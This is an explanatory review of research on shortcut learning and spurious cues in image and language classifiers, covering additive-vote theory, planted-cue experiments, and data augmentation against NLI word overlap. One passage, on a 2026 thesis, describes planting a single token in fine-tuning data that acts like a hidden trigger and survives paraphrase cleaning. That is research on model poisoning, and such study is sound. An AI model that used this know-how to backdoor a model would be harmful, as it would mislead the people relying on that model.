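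Their experiments show the same pattern in nonlinear models, though the interaction between spurious features is small. They trained a network to predict whether a celebrity in a photograph is wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Removing the earrings feature lowered average accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. It raised accuracy from 33.3% to 59.1% for people with earrings and no lipstick, and lowered it from 95.0% to 84.1% for people with both. Another model could use both earrings and hair color. Removing hair color widened the gap between ordinary accuracy and worst-case accuracy under changes to the earrings feature from 15.4 to 16.8 points. It also lowered accuracy for people with earrings and no lipstick from 37.0% to 33.3%.

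Errors shifted much more in a test on text. Khani and Liang trained a classifier to detect toxic comments and replaced 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a placeholder. Average accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 89.0%. On toxic comments, the largest accuracy gap between terms narrowed from 70.1 to 28.4 points. But among comments that contained "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones.

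*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the usual name, taken from the arcade game, to the observation that removing one shortcut strengthens another. Song and colleagues, for example, credit the observation to Li and colleagues in their survey. They list the way shortcuts affect each other as a problem for future work, and say it is harder when a shortcut is unknown. Khani and Liang had shown the effect in images more than two years earlier. Li and colleagues showed that it occurs with common remedies, using image data built for the purpose. In their UrbanCars dataset, a model must tell urban cars from country cars. In training, the background and an object beside the car each match the label 95% of the time.

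In Alavi's rerun of this benchmark, a standard model lost 8.3 points when only the background was misleading and 10.1 points when only the object was. A popular remedy, retraining with extra weight on examples that an early version of the model got wrong, cut the background drop to 1.2 points but increased the object drop to 16.4.

### Adding up the votes

Alavi's *Peel, Don't Whack* gives a formula for when this happens. The paper is a single-author preprint. Alavi discloses using AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design and run the experiments, and interpret the results, and takes responsibility for all of it. The experiments therefore need independent replication more than most. Readers can check the central formula by hand, because it follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines.

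Suppose that each example has one core feature and several cues, and that each of them points to the right label with a fixed probability. Suppose also that among examples with the same label, the features vary independently of one another. If both labels are equally common, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds from the separate features, so their logarithms add up. A feature that is right with probability *p* contributes

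$$v = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is its *vote*. Logistic regression with unlimited data learns exactly these votes. To cover a cue, the designer edits every training example so that the cue points to either label at random. The cue is then right half the time, its vote is log(0.5/0.5) = 0, and the other votes stay the same. For an example whose core feature points to the right label, the model's total score in favour of that label is

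$$M = v_{\text{core}} + \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that point right}}} v_j \;-\; \sum_{\substack{\text{uncovered cues}\\ \text{that mislead}}} v_j,$$

and the answer is right if *M* is positive.

In an invented NLI task, the core feature predicts the correct label 80% of the time, a negation cue 90% and an overlap cue 85%. The core feature's accuracy is below 100% because some labels are wrong and models misread some sentences. The three votes are 1.39, 2.20 and 1.73, respectively. The table gives the score *M* in each group before and after coverage.

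| | Nothing covered | Negation covered | Overlap covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither cue misleads** | +5.32 | +3.12 | +3.58 | +1.39 |
| **Only negation misleads** | +0.92 | +3.12 | −0.81 | +1.39 |
| **Only overlap misleads** | +1.85 | −0.35 | +3.58 | +1.39 |
| **Both mislead** | −2.55 | −0.35 | −0.81 | +1.39 |

In the row where only overlap misleads, the original model is right because the core feature and the negation cue together outweigh the overlap cue. Covering negation removes its contribution of 2.20, which lowers the score from +1.85 to −0.35 and makes the answers wrong. The model had been right partly because of a shortcut, and the core feature alone is too weak to outweigh overlap. In general, the model stops getting a group right exactly when the covered cue had pointed to the right answer there and had contributed at least as much as the group's original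 score.

In the worst case, where both cues mislead, the score still rises from −2.55 to −0.35. Alavi proves that the worst case always improves in this model. The worst group is the one in which every uncovered cue misleads, and covering another cue can only raise that group's score. Worst-group accuracy therefore never falls as coverage grows, but it may not rise. In this example, it stays at zero until the designer covers both cues.

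Ordinary test accuracy would do little to show that the model still relies on a shortcut. When training covers neither shortcut, any two of the three features outweigh the third, so the model follows the majority and is right 94% of the time on data like the training set. When training covers only negation, overlap always outweighs the core feature, so the model follows overlap alone and is right 85% of the time. When training covers both, accuracy is 80%. A designer who covered only negation might accept the drop to 85% as a necessary result of making the model robust, without knowing that it now depends entirely on overlap.

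Training does not always need to cover every shortcut. If the overlap cue were right only 75% of the time, its vote would be 1.10, and the core feature could outweigh it alone. Covering negation would then leave every group with a positive score. Partial coverage is enough when the core vote exceeds the sum of all the uncovered votes, so a stronger core feature can make up for gaps in coverage. This is the best theoretical reason to expect better pretrained models to be less affected by uncovered shortcuts. However, nobody can check this condition for unknown shortcuts, because calculating the sum requires knowing which features contribute to it.

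The rule also explains how accuracy can fall without any shortcut growing stronger. The overlap vote stays at 1.73, and only the votes against it change. In Khani and Liang's example, by contrast, the weight on the remaining spurious feature does grow. The results differ because Alavi's cues are independent given the label, so each carries separate information. If two cues always agreed, a model could split one vote between them, and after a designer covered one, the other would take over the whole vote. Real cues probably fall between these two cases. In MultiNLI, about half of the counterexamples to the overlap rule contain an unmatched negation, which suggests that the two cues are not independent there.

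The theory also makes the strong assumption that the designer edits every example. Augmentation usually adds edited copies to the originals, so the model still relies partly on the covered cue. In Alavi's simulations, 98.4% of the predicted losses occurred when every example was edited, compared with 35% when only half were. Incomplete editing reduces this side effect because it also removes less of the model's reliance on the covered cue.

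### Planted shortcuts in images

The simulations use data that match the theory, so their good fit is less informative than the tests on deep networks. Alavi trained image networks from scratch to tell cats from dogs and added four cues to the pictures, such as a colored corner patch and a tint, each of which matched the correct label 95% of the time. The standard network scored 99.2% on ordinary test pictures and 0% on its worst group. Training that covered all four cues raised worst-group accuracy to 70.9%, close to the roughly 73% possible from the animals' appearance alone in this setup.

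Alavi then tried every combination of covered cues and measured how covering each additional cue changed accuracy in each group. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points when the newly covered cue had pointed to the right answer and another cue still misled the network. The one failed prediction was that accuracy would not change in groups where only covered cues pointed to the wrong answer. It fell by 8.5 points. Alavi attributes this drop to pictures in which the network misidentifies the animal but had previously answered correctly because of the planted cues.

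A larger version, with eight planted cues, tested whether training against some shortcuts weakens the rest. Alavi covered four cues exactly and looked at the 15 groups in which only uncovered cues misled. Average accuracy on these groups fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven groups dropped significantly and none improved. In the other four, only one cue misled, and the remaining uncovered cues could still outweigh it. Accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed (99.9% to 99.2%), and the worst group stayed at 0%. The worst group improved only when training covered all eight cues, reaching 68.6%.

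The experiment makes large losses more likely, because cats and dogs are hard to tell apart in small pictures and the cues are easy to learn. Losses were much smaller on a more realistic task, in which Alavi pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds and added a watermark to some of them. The background indicated the correct label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. The network had already learned general visual features from a large collection of photographs. Covering only the background in training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background covered, 85.8% with the watermark covered, and 98.2% with both covered. With a strong core feature, partial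 coverage was clearly worthwhile, even though it hurt one group each time.

### A small test on language

Alavi's only test on text trained BERT on MultiNLI and evaluated it on HANS. A larger language model rewrote premises and hypotheses according to 12 instructions, such as to add a negation, raise or lower word overlap, change names or make the hypothesis wordier. Separate models checked that the label still held and that the result read like normal text. BERT was then trained on all 12 kinds of rewrite.

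After training with rewrites, the model's HANS accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.7%, with almost no change on MultiNLI. On the half of HANS where overlap misleads, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 31.7%, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. The gain took 12,000 extra training steps; after 4,000, overall HANS accuracy was only 59.4%. Alavi did not include a model trained for the same extra steps without rewrites, so longer training may account for part of the difference. A method that was given the overlap features in advance did better, with 69.8% overall and 58.5% on the misleading half.

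Two details fit the theory, though neither tests it directly. Alavi also tried a procedure that chose rewrite types one at a time. HANS accuracy fell to 56.6% with the first type, wordier hypotheses, and recovered to 62.3% only as the procedure added more types. The rewrites also included few of the counterexamples needed for HANS. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains the whole hypothesis, so "all 12 families" did not cover overlap well. The cues in this dataset could not be varied exactly, unlike those in Alavi's pictures, so the formula has no quantitative test on language yet.

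The same full set of rewrites helped two other models less. It raised a stronger model, DeBERTa, from 77.3% to 79.3% on HANS, and a small version of the language model Qwen from 67.7% to 68.7%.

### How redundant shortcuts escape detection

Under the additive rule, changing one cue at a time and checking whether the answer changes can miss cues that the model uses. In the invented NLI task, consider an example on which all three features agree, with a score of 5.32. Reversing the negation cue lowers the score to 0.92, and reversing the overlap cue lowers it to 1.85. Neither change alters the answer, but reversing both cues together gives −2.55, which does. The test would still reveal these cues on other examples, where the features already disagree and a single change can reverse the answer.

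Such revealing examples become rarer as the number of cues grows. With eight cues that are each right 95% of the time, every vote is 2.94, and reversing one cue can change the answer only if at least three of the others already point the wrong way. That happens on about 0.4% of examples. In Alavi's eight-cue experiment, randomising any one cue changed at most 1.3% of the answers, and in three of five runs a test based on changed answers detected none of the eight. A model can therefore use every shortcut on the list and still pass a separate check for each one.

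Measuring how far an edit moves the score, instead of whether it changes the answer, solved this problem and found all eight cues in every run. Alavi uses this measurement in a procedure called PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn). It tries a list of candidate edits, keeps those that move the score more than irrelevant edits do, audits a sample for damage to the core feature, retrains on the remaining edits and repeats. PEEL can only detect a cue if at least one candidate edit changes it.

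A more ambitious version proposes its own candidate shortcuts by comparing the model's mistakes with its most confident successes. Without group labels, it identified the background and the objects beside the cars as shortcuts in the standard bird and car benchmarks. When it could choose among exact edits taken from the benchmarks' construction, it reached worst-group accuracies of 93.5% and 94.1%, above the best method that used group labels. When an image generator made the edits, it reached only 80.0% and 72.0%. On the task of recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, its worst-group accuracy was 42.8%, slightly below the untreated model's 44.8%.

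On language, the procedure didn't find the known shortcuts. It confirmed differences in style and complexity, plus the word "because", which crowd workers had often used in neutral hypotheses. It never proposed word overlap, since neither its word counts nor the language model that read the sentence pairs captured how a hypothesis relates to its premise. The word counts revealed negation, but the later steps discarded it. In one run, the language model classified it as part of the core feature, which is defensible.

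### When an edit changes the right answer

Coverage also fails when the edits are wrong. A rewriter that adds a negation might turn "The actor paid the judge" into "The actor did not pay the judge" and keep the label "entailment". If the checker accepts this pair, the model trains on an example that pairs the core feature with the wrong label. Joshi and He (2022) documented such errors in counterfactual augmentation for text.

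In the additive model, these errors weaken the core vote. Take the variant in which the core feature is right 80% of the time and the one uncovered cue 75%, so that the core feature just prevails. If 10% of the accepted edits are wrong in this way, the core feature is right on only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the training examples, and its vote falls from 1.39 to 1.05. The uncovered cue, with 1.10, now outweighs it. More generally, if the core feature is right with probability *p* and the one uncovered cue with probability *q*, the share of wrong edits has to stay below

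$$\delta^* = \frac{p-q}{2p-1},$$

which is 8.3% here. With every cue covered, *q* becomes 0.5 and the limit rises to 50%. A designer who has missed a shortcut therefore has much less room for bad edits, and cannot calculate how much less without knowing the missed shortcut's strength.

If the training data otherwise contain no counterexamples and the model fits them perfectly, a single wrong edit can make the model follow an uncovered cue over the core feature. The model has to override the core feature to fit that example, and it can do so by relying on a cue that is always right. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, one wrong edit drove worst-group accuracy to zero after 873 training steps. This result is fragile, since penalising large weights or adding one genuine counterexample to the uncovered cue restores some of the core feature's influence. Deep networks also degraded more gradually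 in the cat and dog experiment. But in the bird photographs, with only the background covered, 5% wrong edits lowered worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%.

Automatic checkers may let through far more than that. Alavi trained a second network to find image edits that changed the classifier's answers, and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures to descriptions, as the checker. CLIP accepted 79% of the edits that had damaged the animal in the cat and dog pictures and 92% of those that had damaged the bird. In every run, the corresponding search on text first chose the instruction to make hypotheses wordier. It later chose the instruction to add a negation. These were the two kinds of rewrite for which a second checker most often rejected the original label. Changing the right answer is an easy way to change a competent model's answer, so a search that rewards changed answers tends to collect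 edits that do this unless the checker is very good.

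## Controlled experiments with planted shortcuts in text

Researchers plant a shortcut in text by adding a cue to examples with a particular label. They therefore know how strong the cue is, which examples contradict it and what the core feature is. They can also give the training method no information about the cue and still test whether the model relies on it, which is impossible with a shortcut nobody knows about. But planted cues are less realistic. They may be easier to learn than natural ones, and they usually vary independently of the rest of the text, unlike negation in NLI. These experiments can show that a training method has a certain effect, but not how often the effect occurs in real data.

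### One easy cue and four harder features

Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, reduced the problem to sequences of ten numbers. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one item at a time, had to label each sequence 1 or 0. The cue, which they call the weak feature, was the number 2 anywhere in the sequence. The core feature, which they call the strong feature, was one of four properties:

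- the sequence contains a 1
- it begins with a repeated number
- its first and last numbers match
- the same number appears twice in a row somewhere

Jha and colleagues graded each property's difficulty by training the network to detect it directly and measuring how much information the network needed. This ranged from about 280 bits for the first property to 250,000 for the last.

The initial training set had 200,000 sequences. Half had both the cue, a 2 in the sequence, and the core feature, with label 1. The other half had neither, with label 0. Jha and colleagues then added up to 100,000 each of two kinds of counterexample. Cue-only sequences contain a 2 but not the core feature and have label 0. Core-only sequences have the core feature but no 2 and have label 1. They trained 1,191 models across combinations of ten amounts of each kind and four core features, with about three runs per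 setting.

They measured accuracy separately on the four possible kinds of test sequence because each rule a model might follow leaves a different pattern of errors.

| Rule | Both | Neither | Cue only | Core only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer 1 if there is a 2** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| **Always answer 1** | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| **Answer 1 if there is a 2 and the core feature** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
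| **Answer 1 if there is the core feature** | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary test set would contain only the first two kinds of sequence, so it could not distinguish the first rule from the last.

Cue-only counterexamples reduced the errors they targeted but had little other effect. In a regression across all the models, adding more of them raised cue-only accuracy (standardised coefficient 0.37) but had no significant effect on core-only accuracy (0.03, p = 0.25). Adding more core-only counterexamples raised core-only accuracy (0.46) and somewhat lowered cue-only accuracy (−0.14).

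The results depended heavily on how difficult the core feature was. When the core feature was the presence of a 1, the network learned to use it even with only one cue-only example for every 10,000 sequences that had both features. When the core feature was a number repeated twice in a row, even one cue-only example for every sequence with both features was not enough. The network stopped relying on the cue, a 2, but made little use of the repetition unless the training data also contained very many core-only examples.

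Adding a small number of counterexamples could also lower accuracy on some sequences. Up to about 2,000 core-only examples, or 1% of the training data, accuracy rose on core-only sequences and those with both features, but stayed flat or fell on cue-only sequences and those with neither feature. This looks like a move from the first rule in the table towards the second. Core-only sequences and those with neither feature don't contain a 2, so a network that had started to use the core feature would have output 1 more often on the core-only ones. That difference did not grow at first. With more counterexamples, all four accuracies rose together, which no rule based on the 2 alone can produce. Adding cue-only examples led to similar but noisier phases.

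The new rule is an inference from these error patterns and may not fully explain the network's behaviour. Around the 1% level, adding cue-only examples sometimes hurt performance on the hardest feature. Jha and colleagues suggest that the network had by then learned something else, such as particular pairs of neighbouring numbers, which would not help on test sequences made from different numbers. They also can't say whether the threshold is a proportion of the data (1%) or an absolute number of examples (2,000), because they did not vary the size of the original training set.

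The third rule in the table, "a 2 and the core feature", helps explain why cue-only examples are not enough. If the training data contain no core-only sequences, this rule gives the right label for every training example, and so does the core feature alone. With the hardest core feature and 0 or 10 core-only examples, no number of cue-only examples reduced the core-only errors. With the two hardest features, networks trained on many cue-only examples never reached high accuracy on core-only sequences, although they reached perfect accuracy on the other three kinds. These results are close to the third row of the table.

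Jha and colleagues note that most augmentation of real datasets adds cue-only examples because they are easier to make. For word overlap, a template can produce non-entailed pairs that share all their words, such as the one about the doctor and the actor. A person usually has to write entailed pairs without that overlap, but the original training data may already contain plenty of them. About a third of MultiNLI's pairs are entailed, and fewer than 2% of those have complete overlap. Jha and colleagues started with data that were much more extreme in this respect than MultiNLI, the best-known natural case.

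### Why a model can ignore a feature it represents

The LSTM learned everything from the number sequences, whereas pretrained models already encode a lot of information about language. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that a fine-tuned model's use of a core feature depends on how easily it can extract that feature from its pretrained representation, compared with the cue. They proposed that it also depends on the share of cue-only examples in the training data, which count as evidence against the shortcut.

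Their measure of ease, *minimum description length*, is the number of bits needed to communicate whether each example has the feature, given the model's representation. The description is short if a classifier learns to detect the feature accurately from few examples. A feature can therefore be detectable with high accuracy and still have a long description, if the classifier needs many examples to learn it. This could explain the BERT results on HANS. BERT might represent who did what to whom, but need fewer examples to learn to use word overlap.

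Lovering and colleagues first repeated the number experiment, replacing between 0% and 50% of the training data with cue-only examples. When the core feature was as easy to extract as the cue, the network made no errors with only 0.1% of the training data cue-only. When the core feature was whether the first and last numbers match, the network failed even when a large portion of the data contradicted the shortcut.

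Lovering and colleagues then created 20 datasets of English sentences, each with a different combination of core feature and cue and 2,000 examples to begin with. They trained models to judge whether the sentences were grammatical. The pretrained models were BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2. In one dataset, the core feature was whether "ever" falls within the scope of a negation, and the cue was whether the sentence contains a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has both, while "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" has only the cue and is ungrammatical. Across the number and sentence experiments, they found statistically significant correlations supporting their hypothesis that models need less evidence against the shortcut when the core feature is easier to extract.

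These correlations are useful for predicting which shortcuts will persist, but Lovering cautions in a summary that the team had not shown the link to be causal. Their English test sets also contained no core-only sentences, which were often hard to generate. The experiments with pretrained models therefore did not test the kind of sentence on which accuracy had been hardest to raise in the number task.

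The findings give some reason to hope that better pretraining could make core features easier to use. In *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), researchers pretrained versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words, then gave them ambiguous tasks that either a surface feature or a linguistic one could solve. The models preferred the linguistic feature only at the larger amounts of pretraining, though they could already represent such features with less. Changing the fine-tuning method may not be enough to remove the problem, since *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same kind of bias when models learned from rewards instead of labels.

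### Two cues, one of them hidden from the method

None of these experiments had a second shortcut for the model to switch to. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) planted two independent cues in each of six datasets and gave the training method information about only one. Three datasets used pairs of number sequences, and three used English sentences. In the commonsense dataset, one premise was "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders", and the model had to decide whether "he" meant the sniper. The known cue was a particular word in an added introductory phrase, and the unknown cue was whether the introductory phrases of the premise and hypothesis matched.

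The three methods they tested with BERT do not add counterexamples. They change how BERT learns from the existing examples, using the predictions of a "teacher" that relies on the known cue:

- **Reweighting** gives each example a weight proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the teacher assigns to the right label. If *p* is 0.95, the example gets a tenth of the weight of one without the cue, for which the teacher's probability is 0.5.
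- **Product of experts** combines the teacher's probabilities with BERT's during training, so that BERT gains little from repeating what the cue already predicts.
- **Confidence regularisation** trains BERT to be less confident on examples that the known cue makes easy.

Reweighting brought reliance on the known cue close to zero in every task. The table shows how often the model's answers followed the *hidden* cue. A model that ignored it would score about 50%.

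| Task | Untreated | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Which first number is greater** | 53.4% | 59.0% | 60.3% | 58.7% |
| **Which sum is greater** | 60.6% | 90.4% | 62.7% | 56.3% |
| **Divisibility of sums** | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 76.0% |
| **Synonyms and antonyms** | 75.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 82.5% |
| **Logical "and" and "or"** | 63.7% | 90.4% | 74.6% | 62.7% |
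| **Commonsense pronouns** | 72.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 65.2% |

Removing the known cue with reweighting or product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden one. Confidence regularisation reduced that reliance in three of the six tasks, although Ravichander and colleagues write that removing the known cue consistently increased it. The results are still the clearest demonstration in text that a method can reduce a model's reliance on the shortcut it targets while increasing its reliance on another. A designer who tested only for the known cue would have seen complete success. On test pairs with neither cue, reweighting barely changed accuracy, which fell from 83.0% to 80.1% on the sums, for example, and stayed around 50% on the divisibility and commonsense tasks.

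The increase was largest where the task was hard for BERT. The additive theory in the previous section would predict this, because a weak core feature cannot outweigh the remaining cue. In a separate test on synonyms and antonyms, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied more on the hidden cue as Ravichander and colleagues corrupted more labels. Removing all examples with the known cue increased this reliance most.

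Ravichander and colleagues report that the same conclusions held for DeBERTa-large, a stronger model. Their datasets had at most two cues, both simple. However, the same problem seems to occur with biases that nobody planted. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested ten language models and found that reducing one social bias often worsened others.

### Subtler cues and larger models

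A cue such as the number 2 is easy to find and remove, so Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, planted cues that look more natural. They used Yelp reviews of businesses, short texts labelled by emotion, and beer reviews. The simplest cue was the word "honestly". At full strength, it appeared in none of the one-star Yelp reviews, a quarter of the two-star ones, and so on up to all of the five-star ones. Other cues were any of 15 phrases with a similar meaning, a mention of a country instead of a city, formal instead of casual language, and Shakespeare's style instead of Hemingway's. A language model rewrote the texts for the last two. For the beer reviews, the model being tested had to rate how the beer felt in the mouth, and the cues were whether the review also discussed the aroma and whether its opinions of the two matched.

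Zhou and colleagues tested each model on texts where the cue was linked to the label as in training, and on texts where they had altered the link, usually by reversing it. The table gives the difference in macro F1, a score that counts every label equally. A model that ignored the cue would have a difference close to zero.

| Planted cue, full strength | BERT | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 2, 13B | Llama 3, 8B |
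|---|---|---|---|---|
| **"Honestly" (Yelp)** | 31.0 | 4.2 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| **Phrases like "honestly" (Yelp)** | 20.3 | 5.9 | 14.2 | 1.0 |
| **Country or city (Yelp)** | 33.4 | 4.3 | 6.9 | 1.9 |
| **Formal or casual (Yelp)** | 21.5 | 3.0 | 10.0 | 25.1 |
| **Author's style (Yelp)** | 27.1 | 5.4 | 13.4 | 8.4 |
| **Opinion of aroma (beer)** | 21.1 | 2.5 | 8.9 | 22.6 |

The Llama models, with 7 to 13 billion parameters, usually relied on the cues less than BERT did, but greater size did not reliably help. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did worse than the smaller Llama 2 on every row, though its differences in the first three rows and the last are not statistically significant, so the 56.2 deserves little weight. Llama 3 relied less than the smaller Llama 2 on countries and cities, but much more on formality and the opinion of the aroma. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a better model may also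 be better at detecting subtle cues. That is plausible, but the two generations differ in too many ways for this comparison to test it. On the emotion data, imitation of an author's style still lowered each Llama model's score by more than 30 points.

The test of countries and cities also shows that a model can learn a more abstract shortcut than a list of words. The test texts used different names from the training texts, so BERT could be misled only by generalising from one set of countries to another. Someone who removed all the training names from the test data would have missed this shortcut.

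Three methods designed to make classifiers more robust reduced the gap relative to BERT on 11, 9 and 6 of the 12 combinations of dataset and cue. The second method, A2R, selects the sentences that seem to justify the label. It nearly eliminated the effect of countries and cities, which Zhou and colleagues had put in a separate sentence, but did worse than BERT on both style cues in the Yelp reviews. A plausible explanation is that A2R can leave out a separate sentence but not a style that runs through the whole text. Weaker correlations generally produced smaller gaps.

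### Fine-tuning on answers and preferences

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in data used to train models to write answers rather than classify text. They tested three training methods on Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers marked as good or bad. The tasks were school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a maximum sentence length.

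Each of nine datasets came in two versions, one with the planted pattern in 10% of the examples and one with it in 90%. In some datasets, good answers contained an irrelevant date or word that bad answers lacked. In others, good answers covered an unusually narrow range, such as mathematical results from 1 to 5. The design produced 162 trained models. The table shows average accuracy over the three model sizes for four of the datasets.

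| Planted pattern, 10% → 90% of examples | Supervised | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mathematics: a common word in every good answer** | 55.1% → 56.7% | 77.5% → 78.1% | 80.2% → 80.7% |
| **Mathematics: results from 1 to 5** | 53.8% → 64.3% | 78.7% → 77.9% | 80.0% → 75.1% |
| **Documents: a date in every good answer** | 39.9% → 42.3% | 31.1% → 30.2% | 30.4% → 31.7% |
| **Documents: every good answer is "no answer"** | 46.5% → 10.8% | 30.9% → 28.4% | 30.7% → 20.0% |

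Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere, and that preference methods do better in mathematics while supervised fine-tuning does better in most document tasks. The scores support this conclusion about accuracy, but they are weaker evidence about resistance to shortcuts, because the preference methods were already far ahead in mathematics when 10% of the examples contained the pattern, and there was no version without the pattern. Two of the three instruction tasks provide little evidence either way, since accuracy was near zero for most models at both levels.

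Stable accuracy also does not show that a model ignored the cue, because a model could learn to put the word "number" in every mathematical answer and still calculate correctly. To detect this, Shuieh and colleagues would have had to count the planted words in the models' answers as well as the correct results. In the overlap problem, by contrast, the shortcut and the core feature sometimes require different answers, so relying on the shortcut can cause errors.

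### A single token

*When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts* (Mateos Salles, 2026), a Brown University honours thesis, examined how little text it takes to plant a shortcut. The models had between 22 million and 8 billion parameters, and the planted tokens were dates, country names or pieces of web-page code. Mateos Salles trained the models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights fixed and trains a small number of added ones. A setting called the rank controls how many. Planting these tokens resembles inserting a secret trigger in a model, but the purpose was to study accidental cues in fine-tuning data.

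In the simplest test, one date token accompanied one of two classes throughout training. Mateos Salles then added the token to all 25,000 test texts. The model predicted the associated class for 24,686 of them (98.7%). When the token had accompanied the other class in training, the model predicted that class for 24,488 (98.0%). An otherwise similar model without the planted token split its predictions 14,003 to 10,997. The training data contained no counterexamples to discourage the shortcut, and a natural cue would rarely be this reliable.

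The effect of the rank depended on the strength of the cue. With one token planted in half of a class's training texts, a higher rank made the smallest model rely more on the token in film reviews. When the planted tokens equalled 10% of a text's length, a higher rank usually reduced reliance on them. In the film reviews, the smallest model's accuracy advantage on texts with the planted tokens fell from 20.1 points at rank 1 to 7.0 at rank 64, but on a set of commonsense questions, the advantage for a model with 3 billion parameters rose from 4.6 to 8.8 points.

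These advantages probably understate how strongly the larger models followed the cue. In this comparison, the tokens kept the same association with the classes as in training, so they could only help, and a model that already got 97% of ordinary texts right could gain at most 3 points. The 8-billion-parameter model gained less than one point on the film reviews. It may have ignored the tokens, or it may have had few errors left for them to correct. Attaching the token to the wrong class, as in the simplest test, would distinguish these explanations.

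Mateos Salles also tried to clean the training data without specifying the planted tokens, by having language models paraphrase the texts or correct their grammar. Neither method reliably removed the tokens, and those that remained were enough to manipulate the trained models.

### Removing a cue and learning the task

Ravichander and colleagues also ran their experiment with the known cue as the only planted shortcut, so BERT had no other planted cue to use once a method removed it. In the divisibility task, reweighting reduced the share of answers that followed the cue from 97.9% to 50.1%, but accuracy on cue-free pairs was 50.1% before and 50.0% after. On commonsense pronouns, that accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.6%. BERT had stopped using the shortcut and was guessing instead. When the task was only to compare the first numbers of two sequences, reweighting raised accuracy from 86.7% to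 95.5% because BERT could learn the core feature.

A small gap between favourable and misleading tests can also come with poor performance on both. In Zhou's Yelp reviews with countries and cities, A2R scored 50.5 with the original correlation and 50.1 with the reversed one, while BERT scored 65.2 and 31.8. A2R did much better than BERT when the cue misled, but its small gap does not mean it had learned to judge reviews well. Llama 3 had a gap almost as small, with higher scores of 68.9 and 67.1.

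A model can therefore unlearn a cue without learning the task, so each needs its own test. One test has to change the cue while keeping the right answer the same, to see whether the model still follows the cue. Another has to measure accuracy where the cue doesn't help, including on examples that have the core feature without the cue. HANS contains no such examples, because every hypothesis in it consists of words from the premise. A model that answered "entailment" only when the premise entailed the hypothesis *and* the words overlapped would get a perfect score on HANS, but would fail on entailed pairs without that overlap.

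## Experiments that augment real datasets against one shortcut

Researchers who augment SNLI or MNLI know only some of the cues a model might use, because nobody planted the cues in these datasets. They can test for a cue if somebody has built a challenge set for it, but they will miss side effects on other cues. Most of these experiments target word overlap because HANS makes it easy to measure.

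### Training on HANS-like examples

Augmentation can work very well when the new examples resemble the test. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 sentence pairs to MNLI, about 8% of its original size. They generated the pairs from the same 30 templates as HANS but left out every pair in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS, and its MNLI accuracy rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. However, the MNLI accuracy of a model that ignores word order fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

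BERT could have achieved this by memorising the templates, so McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with some templates withheld. BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb, where the answer depends on the choice of adverb, such as "certainly" or "probably". But when they withheld entailed passives, such as "The judge was paid by the actor", which entails "The actor paid the judge", BERT got none of them right, even though the overlap rule gives the right answer on these pairs and BERT without augmentation had got almost all such cases right. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the augmented model had learned a new shortcut, answering "non-entailment" whenever the premise was passive, because the counterexamples in its training data still included many non-entailed passives.

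The HANS-like examples also helped on another research group's comparative sentences, which use a different vocabulary and a construction that HANS lacks. The gain was large for short sentences and modest for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect this is because most HANS sentences are short.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT needs examples of every construction. If BERT already represents sentence structure but hasn't learned that structure matters for NLI, a few examples of one construction should improve its answers on others. If it lacks the relevant grammar, it will need many examples of each construction.

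Their most successful method took a hypothesis from MNLI, swapped its subject and object, and used the original as the premise. For instance, it paired the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and labeled the pair "neutral". Some of these labels were wrong. For example, "The buyer met the seller" probably implies "The seller met the buyer", so that pair should not be labeled "neutral". Accuracy on MNLI still stayed at 84%.

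The table shows BERT's accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs, where 50% is chance.

| HANS pairs | No augmentation | With subject–object swaps |
|---|---|---|
| **All lexical overlap cases** | 28% | 73% |
| **Relative clauses** | 33% | 83% |
| **Prepositional phrases** | 41% | 89% |
| **"The managers heard the secretary resigned" / "The managers heard the secretary"** | 2% | 50% |

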